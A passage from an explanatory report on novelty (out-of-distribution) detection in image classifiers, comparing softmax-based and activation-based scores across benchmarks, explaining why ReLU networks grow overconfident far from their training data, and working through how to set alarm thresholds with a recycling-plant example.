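The account explains why softmax scores do well on unrelated datasets, which is what Pearce and colleagues mostly studied. Across five datasets, each tested with the other four as novel inputs, MSP had an average AUROC of 88%. The average was 99% for networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on one of five specialised collections (satellite images, pets, flowers and so on). But that comparison changed the datasets as well as the training, and a satellite image is easy to tell from a flower, so pre-training may explain only part of the improvement. By the same account, softmax scores should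 do worse on closely related classes, because a new breed of dog has most of the features that a dog classifier uses, and the filter will let those features through.

### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

If detection depends on how well a network has learned the features of its known classes, a more accurate classifier should also be a better detector. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that this was often true. They trained a small network on some of a dataset's classes and used the rest as novel inputs, for example six known and four novel classes from CIFAR-10. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95 over several datasets and three training methods.

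They then compared many kinds of network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The correlation was 0.88 for novel classes close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones. Among ResNets, which share a basic design, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00, respectively.

As an explanation, Vaze and colleagues suggest that networks with lower test error should be better calibrated, so low confidence should be a better sign that something is wrong. This is suggestive at best, because good calibration on inputs from the known classes guarantees nothing about other inputs.

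Their practical result is more convincing. They started with the standard MSP baseline and improved the classifier by training it longer, altering the training images in more varied ways, and using label smoothing, which sets the target probabilities slightly below 100% and slightly above 0%. They then replaced MSP with the maximum logit.

| Score and training | AUROC on held-out TinyImageNet classes | Average over six benchmarks |
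|---|---|---|
| MSP, as earlier papers reported it | 57.7% | 79.0% |
| MSP, better training | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| Maximum logit, better training | 83.0% | 94.6% |

On average, better training accounts for about 14 of the 15.6 points gained, and switching to a different score accounts for less than 2. The most elaborate competing method generates artificial confusing examples during training. With the same training improvements, it and the improved baseline performed equally well (94.5%). A lot of the apparent progress in detection methods may therefore have come from comparing them with a poorly trained baseline.

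But the networks in Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet comparison differed in design as well as accuracy. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the design fixed by using 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training recipes. They tested 21 detectors on eight novel datasets. Averaged over the detectors, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to the standard recipe's 76.2% (rank correlation 0.38). The correlation was close to zero above that level (−0.08) and over all the models (0.04).

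Even the rising part is hard to attribute to accuracy. Most of the models below the standard level had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist images altered to fool it. This training lowers accuracy but also shrinks the gaps between logits, which alone could worsen detection by many of the scores. High-accuracy training recipes that blend images together compress the activations and narrow the range of maximum logits, so known and novel inputs are harder to separate.

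The two studies are compatible if higher accuracy improves detection when it comes from a larger network or from fixing inadequate training, but not when it comes from techniques that compress the logits. The frozen-weights experiment had already shown that accuracy and detection do not always improve together.

Part of the link for MSP is also arithmetic. Known images that the classifier gets wrong tend to have low confidence, so they look novel. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, MSP had an average AUROC of 90.7% when the known images were correctly classified, but only 67.7% when they were misclassified. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of image is. Raising accuracy from 60% to 80% would therefore raise it from 81.5% to 86.1%, even if the classifier responded to novel images just as before. Arithmetic can't explain the whole link, because Krumpl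 and colleagues saw the same rise and fall among correctly classified images alone.

### Results on large benchmarks

OpenOOD, the benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, compares about 40 methods under the same conditions. Each table cell gives the AUROC on near novelty, then on far novelty. All the classifiers are ResNets. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
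|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

On the full ImageNet, the later scores are clearly better than MSP at detecting far novelty. Energy and maximum logit gain about 4 points, and ASH gains more than 10. On near novelty, energy is no better than MSP and ASH gains only 2 points. MSP has the highest near-novelty score in the table on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200. ASH, the best method on ImageNet, is by far the worst on CIFAR-10.

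ODIN, ReAct and ASH also had some advantage because Zhang and colleagues tuned these methods' settings on held-out novel images. The classes in those images did not appear in the tests, which makes this much stricter than tuning on the test data. But for ImageNet, the tuning images came from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the three far-novelty test sets.

Far-novelty tests often mix semantic and covariate shift. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to isolate the semantic shift. They took new classes from the larger database that ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from, so that both sets of photographs had gone through the same collection process, and removed ambiguous classes by hand. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes. The table shows average AUROCs over 13 convolutional networks for this dataset and for OpenImage-O.

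| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| ASH (one version) | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% |

ASH's 5.5-point advantage disappears, and the best of the nine methods tested, a score based on cosines, beats MSP by only 0.9 points. ReAct does much worse than MSP, although it beat MSP on ImageNet in OpenOOD. One possible reason is that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran ReAct on all 13 networks with its developers' recommended settings instead of retuning it.

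The later scores also react to known objects that look different, as we would expect if their advantage comes from the look of the images. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared the new classes with drawings, sculptures and other renderings of known classes. A good detector of new classes would rank the new classes as more novel than the renderings, but MSP did so only 48% of the time, maximum logit 40% and energy 39%, all worse than guessing. They also tested networks with random weights, for which no class is known and every AUROC should be about 50%. Several detectors still scored blurred images as novel and noisy ones as known, so they were responding to image properties unrelated to anything a classifier had learned.

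Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added corrupted and restyled images of known classes to their ImageNet test and counted them as known. MSP's detection performance fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near novelty and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far novelty. A recycling plant should expect a similar drop if its detector starts to treat dirty cans as new objects.

The hardest test so far uses mislabelled images from ImageNet itself. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that carry one of the 1,000 labels but belong to none of the classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. They paired 21 detectors with eight strong classifiers and set each threshold to accept 95% of known images. The best pairing accepted 64% of the novel images as known. With ResNet-50, the best detector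 accepted 80%.

These images are not typical of near novelty, because the dataset includes only images that human checkers had mistaken for a known class. But new objects in practice may be just as easy to confuse with familiar ones, and the collection process leaves no difference in source for a detector to exploit.

For six of the eight classifiers, the best detector was a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations are from those of the training data and doesn't use the softmax. The best pairing of classifier and detector used DINOv3, a large network pre-trained without labels, with only a final layer trained on ImageNet's classes. Zhang and colleagues had similarly found that a classifier built the same way on DINOv2 beat an ordinary supervised one of the same design in every detection test. Better pre-training seems to improve detection more reliably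 than a better scoring formula does, but on this dataset it did not improve detection enough.

### Does any score win consistently?

No score is best on every network, and changing the network can completely reverse the scores' ranking. *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026) reports average AUROCs over five novel datasets for three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

| Network | MSP | Energy | ReAct | SCALE |
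|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 82.7% | 87.5% | 89.6% | 91.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 80.7% | 86.3% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 82.5% | 75.6% | 86.0% | 56.3% |

SCALE is the best of the four on DenseNet and MobileNet but barely better than guessing on EfficientNet. MSP hardly changes between networks. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Swin-T, a vision transformer, with 82.5% for MSP, 71.1% for SCALE and 45.4% for ASH. Swin-T and EfficientNet can both produce negative activations, which ASH and SCALE were not designed for, so this is probably the same weakness that Guglielmo and Masana found. GEN, which uses only the probabilities, did well on Swin-T, with an average false positive rate of 45.0% compared with 57.9% for MSP.

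How well a detector works depends on the training recipe, even when the network's design is fixed. In an experiment by Krumpl and colleagues, the type of novel data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of recipe and detector explained another 21%, far more than either did separately. SCALE had the best average rank (about fifth out of 21), while MSP was among the lower-ranked methods. But SCALE, ASH and ReAct all did best, or nearly so, with the standard recipe, which their developers had probably used when designing them.

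Changing the subject matter can make detection even worse. Wisell and Sekeh (2026), in *SABRE*, applied several scores to CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. They left CLIP unchanged and switched from everyday photographs to microscope images of bowel tissue, with some tissue types as the known classes and others as novel. The AUROC of MSP fell from 87.9% on iNaturalist to 29.9% on one of the tissue datasets, and that of energy fell from 98.5% to 43.6%. Values below 50% mean that novel tissue usually scored as more familiar than known tissue. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 93.1% to 79.6%. Each test used only 250 known and 250 novel images, and CLIP had no training on these tissue types, so a classifier trained on them might not fail in this way. Still, the results on photographs did not indicate that any score would reverse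 on tissue images.

Wisell and Sekeh could correct for it with a small labelled sample from the new domain. They measured each detector's AUROC on the sample, gave no weight to any that did no better than guessing, and combined the rest. On the tissue dataset where MSP had failed worst, weighting all nine detectors this way raised the AUROC from 68.6% to 78.7%, close to the 79.9% of the best single detector. A version that ran at most three detectors per image did about as well with only 50 labelled images. But the sample has to include novel images as well as known ones, so a recycling plant could choose its score this way only after collecting and labelling some of the objects it wanted to detect.

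## Why can a classifier be confident about something it has never seen?

Training shapes a classifier's output only for inputs like its training data. For other inputs, the output depends on how the network happens to extend what it learned. One very common type of network provably gives almost complete confidence on sufficiently extreme inputs. Ordinary photographs are not that extreme. The main problem with them is that a new object may share the features the classifier relies on.

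### Confidence far from the training data

A ReLU network consists of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks become arbitrarily confident along almost every direction away from the origin. For almost any input $x$, there is a class $k$ whose predicted probability $p_k(tx)$ tends to 1 as the multiplier $t$ grows.

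The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces. As long as no unit switches on or off, every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Each on-off pattern holds in one region of the input space. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Multiplying $x$ by a growing $t$ moves it along a straight line away from the origin. This line can't leave a region and return later, because the stretch in between would then have to lie inside the region too. After finitely many crossings, it therefore stays in one region for good. In that region the logit of class $i$ is $t\,(v_i \cdot x) + a_i$, where $v_i$ and $a_i$ are the region's weights and constant for that class. If class $k$ has the largest $v_i \cdot x$, its probability is

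$$p_k(tx) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq k} e^{-t\,(v_k - v_i)\cdot x \,+\, a_i - a_k}}$$

Every exponent tends to minus infinity, so the probability tends to 1.

A simple example has two classes, a single number $x$ as input, and logits of $x$ and $-x$. The confidence is 0.88 at $x = 1$ and 0.99995 at $x = 5$. If all the training data lay between −1 and 1, the classifier would be more confident about 5 than about anything it had trained on. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 only moves the problem to larger inputs, since the confidence still reaches 0.99995 at $x = 50$. The energy score also fails here, because lower energy is meant to indicate a more familiar input, but the score falls from −1.13 at $x = 1$ to −5.00 at $x = 5$.

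The theorem's conditions are mild. No two classes may have identical weights in a region, because their logits would then stay a fixed distance apart. "Almost any input" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the fastest growth. The proof depends on the network's architecture but not on its training. Convolutions, residual connections and pooling keep the pieces flat, but layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, does not. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation keeps the logits bounded, so confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 100%, though its upper limit could still be very close.

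Radial-basis networks behave in the opposite way. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, one for each training example, where $r$ is the distance from the input to that example. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each class gets a probability of about $1/K$. Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. Every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if the distance to the nearest training example satisfies

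$$r_{\min}^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With three classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 10$, a distance of about 2.4 brings every probability within one percentage point of a third. Both kinds of network use softmax, so softmax alone can't be the cause of confidence far from the data.

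The strict result doesn't apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far they can be multiplied. Hein and colleagues tested how much protection this limit gives. They multiplied random noise images until ordinary classifiers reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, and at least 98.7% of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence. These images are strange, since at a factor of 8.1 nearly nine in ten pixel values end up at the maximum, but a faulty camera could produce something similar.

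Measurements in tables, such as medical records, often have no such limit, and a single faulty entry can be extreme. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) extended the theorem to inputs with only one extreme value. If that value affects every logit in the final region, each by a different amount, a single network again becomes fully confident in one class.

Ulmer and Cinà also covered ensembles and dropout, a method that averages over copies of a network with randomly disabled units. As the extreme value grows, several scores settle at fixed levels: MSP, entropy, the variance of the class probabilities between networks, and mutual information, which is the part of the entropy due to disagreement between networks. This requires the value to affect every logit in every network. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such methods can't detect novelty reliably, but a score that settles at a high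 level could still trigger an alarm, for example when two networks become certain of different classes. They found exceptions near decision boundaries, and left open whether the result holds for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use.

Pearce and colleagues argue that low-dimensional examples like the one above are misleading about how much extrapolation contributes to failures on real images. When the input is a single number, the obvious way to make it novel is to increase it, but few people would call a very bright image of a digit a new kind of object. To estimate the causes of failure, they compared entropy with a density score, which flags inputs whose final activations are rare among the training data. The average AUROC over five datasets was 88.4% for entropy and 92.6% for the density score. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to extrapolation and ambiguity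 between known classes combined.

They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to feature overlap, where a novel input produces the same final activations as a known one, so no score computed from those activations can separate the two. Any weakness in their density model would also count as overlap, so the true share may be smaller. The balance also varied widely by dataset. Extrapolation and ambiguity accounted for 9.7 points on a clothing dataset but only 2.0 on CIFAR-100, where overlap accounted for 17.5.

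### Doubt about the label and doubt about novelty

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no change of score can solve the problem. Softmax measures uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to, but a detector needs to measure uncertainty about whether the input belongs to any of them. Scores such as MSP, entropy and energy use the first as a substitute for the second, so they can flag familiar inputs as novel and miss inputs that are novel.

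On the recycling belt, a glass jar with a large metal lid might get 50% glass and 50% metal. Its MSP score would be −0.50, so it would look more novel than the battery at −0.66, even though both of its materials are known. Another battery, with a shiny round casing, might get 99% metal and look as familiar as a can.

The way classifiers are trained would explain the shiny battery's score. A classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks can succeed with a few features, and training doesn't penalise it if dogs share some of them. Li and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks, then showed it dogs. It confidently classified many of them as trucks, with confidence scores that overlapped completely with those for real trucks.

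Li and colleagues also tested the opposite error, low confidence on known inputs, using ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given more than one correct label. A picture of a desk, for example, may also show a keyboard. Several classifiers were much less sure about these photographs than about other known images. The AUROC for separating these photographs from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD was only around 0.6. This comparison deliberately uses known images that are hard to label, so it shows where the scores fail, not how well they do overall.

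In another test, classifiers trained on ImageNet were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about known images, and all the output-based scores did about as well as guessing at telling the two apart. Li and colleagues also measured FPR@95, here the share of novel images accepted as known, for 14 models and three novel datasets. It averaged 66.5% for MSP and over 60% for maximum logit, energy and entropy.

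Li and colleagues' language experiment is harder to interpret. They used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions, the scores classed 95.0% to 95.7% of inputs as known, which is no better than guessing. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is covariate shift, and a detector of new classes should accept those inputs. QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, is a better test because it changes the task. The paper's text gives an FPR@95 above 92% on QNLI, but its table gives 82.6% to 88.4%. Even by the table's figures, most QNLI inputs passed as familiar.

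Mistakes in the training labels can make the confusion worse. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studied classifiers trained on partly wrong labels and found that known inputs they misclassified often got the same scores as novel ones. In the pooled results, 93.2% of the misclassified inputs were in the low-confidence group. A detector that flags low confidence would report many of these inputs as novel.

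### Training on outliers or noise

One remedy is to teach the classifier to be unsure. In outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues show it a large, varied collection of images that belong to no known class and train it to spread its probability evenly over the classes. For a known image $x$ with class $y$ and an outlier $x'$, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x) + \lambda \left( -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i(x') \right)$$

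where $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. With three classes, the part in brackets is 1.10 if the outlier gets a third for each class, 1.38 if it gets the battery's probabilities from the start of the report, and 3.68 if it gets the steel can's. Training therefore pushes hardest against confident mistakes.

The gains were large, even though the outliers came from different datasets than the test images. The AUROC of MSP rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for a CIFAR-10 classifier, from 64.9% to 92.2% for one trained on 200 ImageNet classes, and from 82.7% to 97.7% for a newsgroup-post classifier. A house-number classifier exposed only to natural photographs as outliers even became better at detecting emojis.

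Li and colleagues object that the classifier also becomes less confident about known objects that look unusual. In their test on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure improved detection on most novel datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed. The harm may depend on how heavily the classifier is trained on outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned most of their image classifiers for ten passes through the data, with $\lambda$ chosen to leave accuracy almost unchanged. Li and colleagues trained from scratch for 100 passes, with two outliers for every known image.

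Noise is easier to obtain than a collection of outliers. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised the classifier's confidence on them. In a stronger version, they first altered each noise image, within limits, to make the classifier as confident as possible, then trained on the altered image. The table shows AUROCs for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Novel inputs | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on worst-case noise |
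|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| House numbers | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

Training on noise did not reduce accuracy, and it made house numbers much easier to detect. It did not do the same for photographs of other objects, probably because they share far more features with the known classes than noise does. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the pattern of the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. The problem described by the theorem also remains after training on noise. For CIFAR-10, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose only from 8.1 to 45.3.

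### A class for everything else

Adding a "none of these" class lets a classifier directly flag an input as possibly novel, but the training examples for that class still have to represent everything that might turn up. Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as known classes and with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none". The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

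The ReLU theorem also applies to the extra "none" class. Along a given direction, the fastest-growing logit may belong to "none" or to a known class, and ordinary training does not determine which. Rashid and colleagues solve this with PreLoad, which computes the extra logit from the squares of the last layer's activations, using only positive weights. The known classes' logits grow at most in proportion to the activations, so the extra logit eventually exceeds them.

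In the example with logits $x$ and $-x$, suppose $x is the activation and the extra logit, for "none", is $0.1x^2 - 3$. At $x = 5$ the extra logit is −0.5, and the classifier is still 99.6% confident in a known class. It chooses "none" only when $x$ is above about 12.4.

Rashid and colleagues compared this method with others on random images multiplied by 10,000 and on six more realistic novel datasets, two of them noise. The table gives FPR@95, where lower is better.

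| Training | CIFAR-10, multiplied images | CIFAR-10, realistic | CIFAR-100, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0% | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary "none" class | 20.0% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| PreLoad | 0.0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

Over five runs on the multiplied images, the ordinary extra class averages 20% with an error margin of 20 points, which is what one complete failure and four complete successes would give. PreLoad removes that risk. On the realistic images, though, it does about as well as an ordinary extra class, so the problem the theorem describes was not what limited detection there. Both methods trained on 300,000 miscellaneous web images, so a plant that can't collect suitable outliers has no reason to expect the same results.

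### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. An ensemble of networks roughly approximates this distribution. Ideally, weights that the training data barely constrain will be uncertain, and so will the predictions that depend on them.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved a version of this for two classes. A Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to keep confidence below a fixed limit, however extreme the input. If the weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the activations are $h$, the confidence is approximately

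$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{|\mu \cdot h|}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, h^\top \Sigma\, h}}$$

For large activations, the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, so $z$ levels off. In the example with logits $x$ and $-x$, the gap between the logits is $2x$. If the weight of 2 that multiplies $x$ has a standard deviation of 1, confidence is 0.84 at $x = 1$ and 0.95 at $x = 5$, and it approaches a limit of 0.96. A standard deviation of 2 lowers the limit to 0.83, but it also lowers the confidence at $x = 1$ to 0.78.

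Limiting confidence doesn't necessarily improve a novelty score, because the score depends on how inputs rank. In both versions of the example, confidence still rises with $x$, so 5 still looks more familiar than 1. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) note in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* that Bayesian ReLU networks can remain overconfident far from the data. Their extension makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance from the data instead of its square, so uncertainty eventually reaches its maximum without changing predictions near the training data.

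Li and colleagues object that uncertainty about the weights is still uncertainty about labels. Unlimited data from the known classes would remove uncertainty about the weights, but novel objects would still exist. They tested this with a Bayesian last layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, its detection of novel inputs got worse and approached that of an ordinary classifier.

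The experiment is less conclusive about ensembles of whole networks. It changed only the last layer, on top of fixed features, and that layer has so few weights that a few known classes can determine them. Separately trained networks could still disagree about features that never mattered for the known classes, though nothing guarantees that they will.

### Distances between activations

The Mahalanobis distance, the activation-based score from the previous section, does not measure doubt about which label is right, because an ambiguous known image can still lie close to other known images.

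A novelty score can't recover features that the network never learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, reaching 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The activations for dogs and cats overlapped heavily because training had not required the network to distinguish them, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

Even when the activations contain the difference, the Mahalanobis distance may obscure it by including irrelevant differences. Li and colleagues compressed the activations of four ImageNet classifiers into a small number of combined features, choosing the number that worked best for each set of novel images. This raised the distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the combined features that worked for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and nature photographs, so choosing the right features requires knowing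 what kind of novelty to expect.

Combining the distance with MSP does not reliably help either. The sum beat each score alone for some networks on textures, but had no clear advantage on nature photographs or ImageNet-OOD.

### Larger pretrained models

Pretraining on varied data gives a network many features that its eventual task doesn't need, and some of these may distinguish new objects. In Pearce and colleagues' comparison, the density score's average AUROC was almost 100% with pretrained networks and 92.6% without pretraining, though the datasets also differed.

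Li and colleagues agree that pretraining generally improves detection but deny that scale removes the underlying problem. To estimate how much information a network's activations contain, they trained a simple classifier on both known and novel images, which no real detector could do. Even for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision model, this classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points short of perfect, and real detectors did worse.

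They call the shortfall irreducible, meaning that no detector using those activations could avoid it. That claim is too strong, because their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might have found differences it missed. The gap between their classifier and the real detectors is stronger evidence, and it suggests that large models often represent a difference between known and novel images that no standard score fully uses.

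Pretraining can also make a test easier if the pretraining data include the supposedly novel classes. Li and colleagues found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for models pretrained on the larger database that its images come from. A recycling plant would benefit in the same way if its pretrained model had already seen thousands of batteries, but this would be weak evidence of how well the model detects objects that were also missing from pretraining.

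### How far does the critique reach?

Li and colleagues show that ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a classifier will be less confident about novel inputs, but they don't show that confidence and novelty are unrelated. An average FPR@95 of 66.5% means that MSP caught about a third of novel images while wrongly flagging 5% of known ones. Flagging images at random at the same rate would have caught only 5% of the novel ones. Pearce and colleagues had already suggested treating a network's ability to recognise the limits of its knowledge as a matter of degree. But their defence mostly concerns unrelated datasets, while Li and colleagues' strongest examples involve novel objects that share features with the known classes.

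Li and colleagues call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but it isn't clear that any detector could do this. That probability depends on how common such an input is among novel inputs, and nobody has a representative sample of the novel inputs that might turn up.

They give a one-dimensional example in which known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel inputs follow one centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best novelty score is then the input's value, which has an AUROC of 92%. Distance from 0 gets only 86%. But if the novel inputs are centred on −2 instead, the first score's AUROC drops to 8%, while distance still gets 86%. Distance is therefore the safer score when the direction of the novelty is unknown, even though it measures how unusual an input is among known ones rather than how likely it is to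 be novel.

Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that if a revised score reverses the order of any two inputs, or makes them tie, its AUROC is lower for some pair of known and novel distributions. The proof uses distributions in which one of the two inputs is the only known input and the other is the only novel one. Real distributions are nothing like this, so a revision can still help on every kind of novelty that occurs at a particular plant. The formula can't guarantee this, so the evidence has to come from the plant's own conditions.

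Some apparent failures also come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one widely used test of near novelty included a trained class among its "novel" ones. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. But the paper also found a similar gap on other benchmarks between ordinary detectors and ones with access to novel examples, which supports part of Li and colleagues' case.

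## When should a score raise an alarm, and does an alarm mean the prediction is wrong?

The best threshold for an alarm depends on what each kind of mistake costs and how common novel inputs are.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Suppose an item has probability $p$ of being novel. A false alarm costs $c_F$ and a miss costs $c_M$, both measured relative to the right decision. Raising an alarm then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_F$, and staying silent has an expected cost of $p\,c_M$. The alarm is cheaper when $p\,c_M > (1-p)\,c_F$, which rearranges to

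$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

If a battery in the shredder costs 99 times as much as stopping the belt for a can, the plant should stop the belt whenever the probability of novelty exceeds 1%. If a missed battery costs only three times as much as a needless stop, the cut-off is 25%. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule of the same form for a classifier that encounters one unknown class.

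A raw novelty score is not this probability, because softmax at best gives the chance of each class assuming the item belongs to one of them. A battery with an MSP of 66%, for example, doesn't have a 34% chance of being novel. The table, adapted from an argument by Narasimhan and colleagues, lists three invented items and the output of a classifier that has learned the known classes perfectly.

| Item | True chance of metal, glass, paper | True chance of novelty | Softmax output |
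|---|---|---|---|
| E | 30%, 30%, 30% | 10% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| F | 3%, 3%, 3% | 91% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| G | 9%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 90% | 90%, 5%, 5% |

E and F get the same MSP, though F is almost certainly novel and E probably isn't. G looks more familiar than E but is nine times as likely to be novel. The maximum logit can also fail because it too contains no information about how novel inputs are distributed.

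Turning a score $s$ into a probability takes two more facts: how common that score is in each group, and what share $\pi$ of all inputs is novel. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{f_{\text{novel}}(s)}{f_{\text{known}}(s)}$$

where $f$ is the frequency of the score within a group. Suppose 1% of items are novel and a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. The plant should then raise an alarm as soon as a score is more common among novel items than among known ones. If only 0.1% of items are novel, the score has to be about ten times as common among novel items.

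### Why a good detector can give mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 95% of novel items and wrongly flags 5% of known ones. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 99%. If 1% of items are novel, a batch of 10,000 contains 100 novel items, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 known items. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are therefore true, a precision of 16%.

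Whether 16% is good enough depends on how much a miss costs compared with a false alarm. If a miss costs 99 times as much, the plant loses the equivalent of 9,900 false alarms per 10,000 items without a detector and 990 with one (495 from the false alarms and 495 from the five misses). If a miss costs only twice as much, the totals are 200 without the detector and 505 with it, so the plant would do better to switch it off or raise the threshold. The detector breaks even when a miss costs about 5.2 times as much as a false alarm.

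A plant would need a false alarm rate below 1% for half its alarms to be true while still catching 95% of the novel items. Benchmarks rarely measure detectors at rates that low. They usually set the threshold to accept 95% of known inputs, which fixes the false alarm rate at 5%.

### What AUROC hides about thresholds

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every known item scores 0.50 and every novel item 0.51, the AUROC is 100%, but a threshold that is off by 0.02 either flags everything or misses everything. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which penalises such a small gap between scores. For scores between 0 and 1, AUTC is the average of the areas under two curves, the false alarm rate and the miss rate, each plotted against the threshold.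 Lower is better. A detector that gives all known items 0 and all novel items 1 gets 0%, and a random one gets 50%.

The area under the false alarm curve equals the average score of the known items, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the average score of the novel items. AUTC therefore simplifies to

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar{s}_{\text{novel}} - \bar{s}_{\text{known}})}{2}$$

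where $\bar{s}$ is a group's average score. In the example it is 49.5%, almost as bad as guessing. But the formula also reveals a weakness, because the gap between two averages says nothing about how much the groups overlap. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge two further limits: stretching the scale of the scores changes the AUTC, and the plain average treats false alarms and misses as equally costly.

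The table compares ODIN with SNGP, a network designed to preserve distances between inputs, after both were trained on CIFAR-10. It shows the share of novel images each one missed at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images.

| Novel images | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: AUTC | ODIN: missed | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: AUTC | SNGP: missed |
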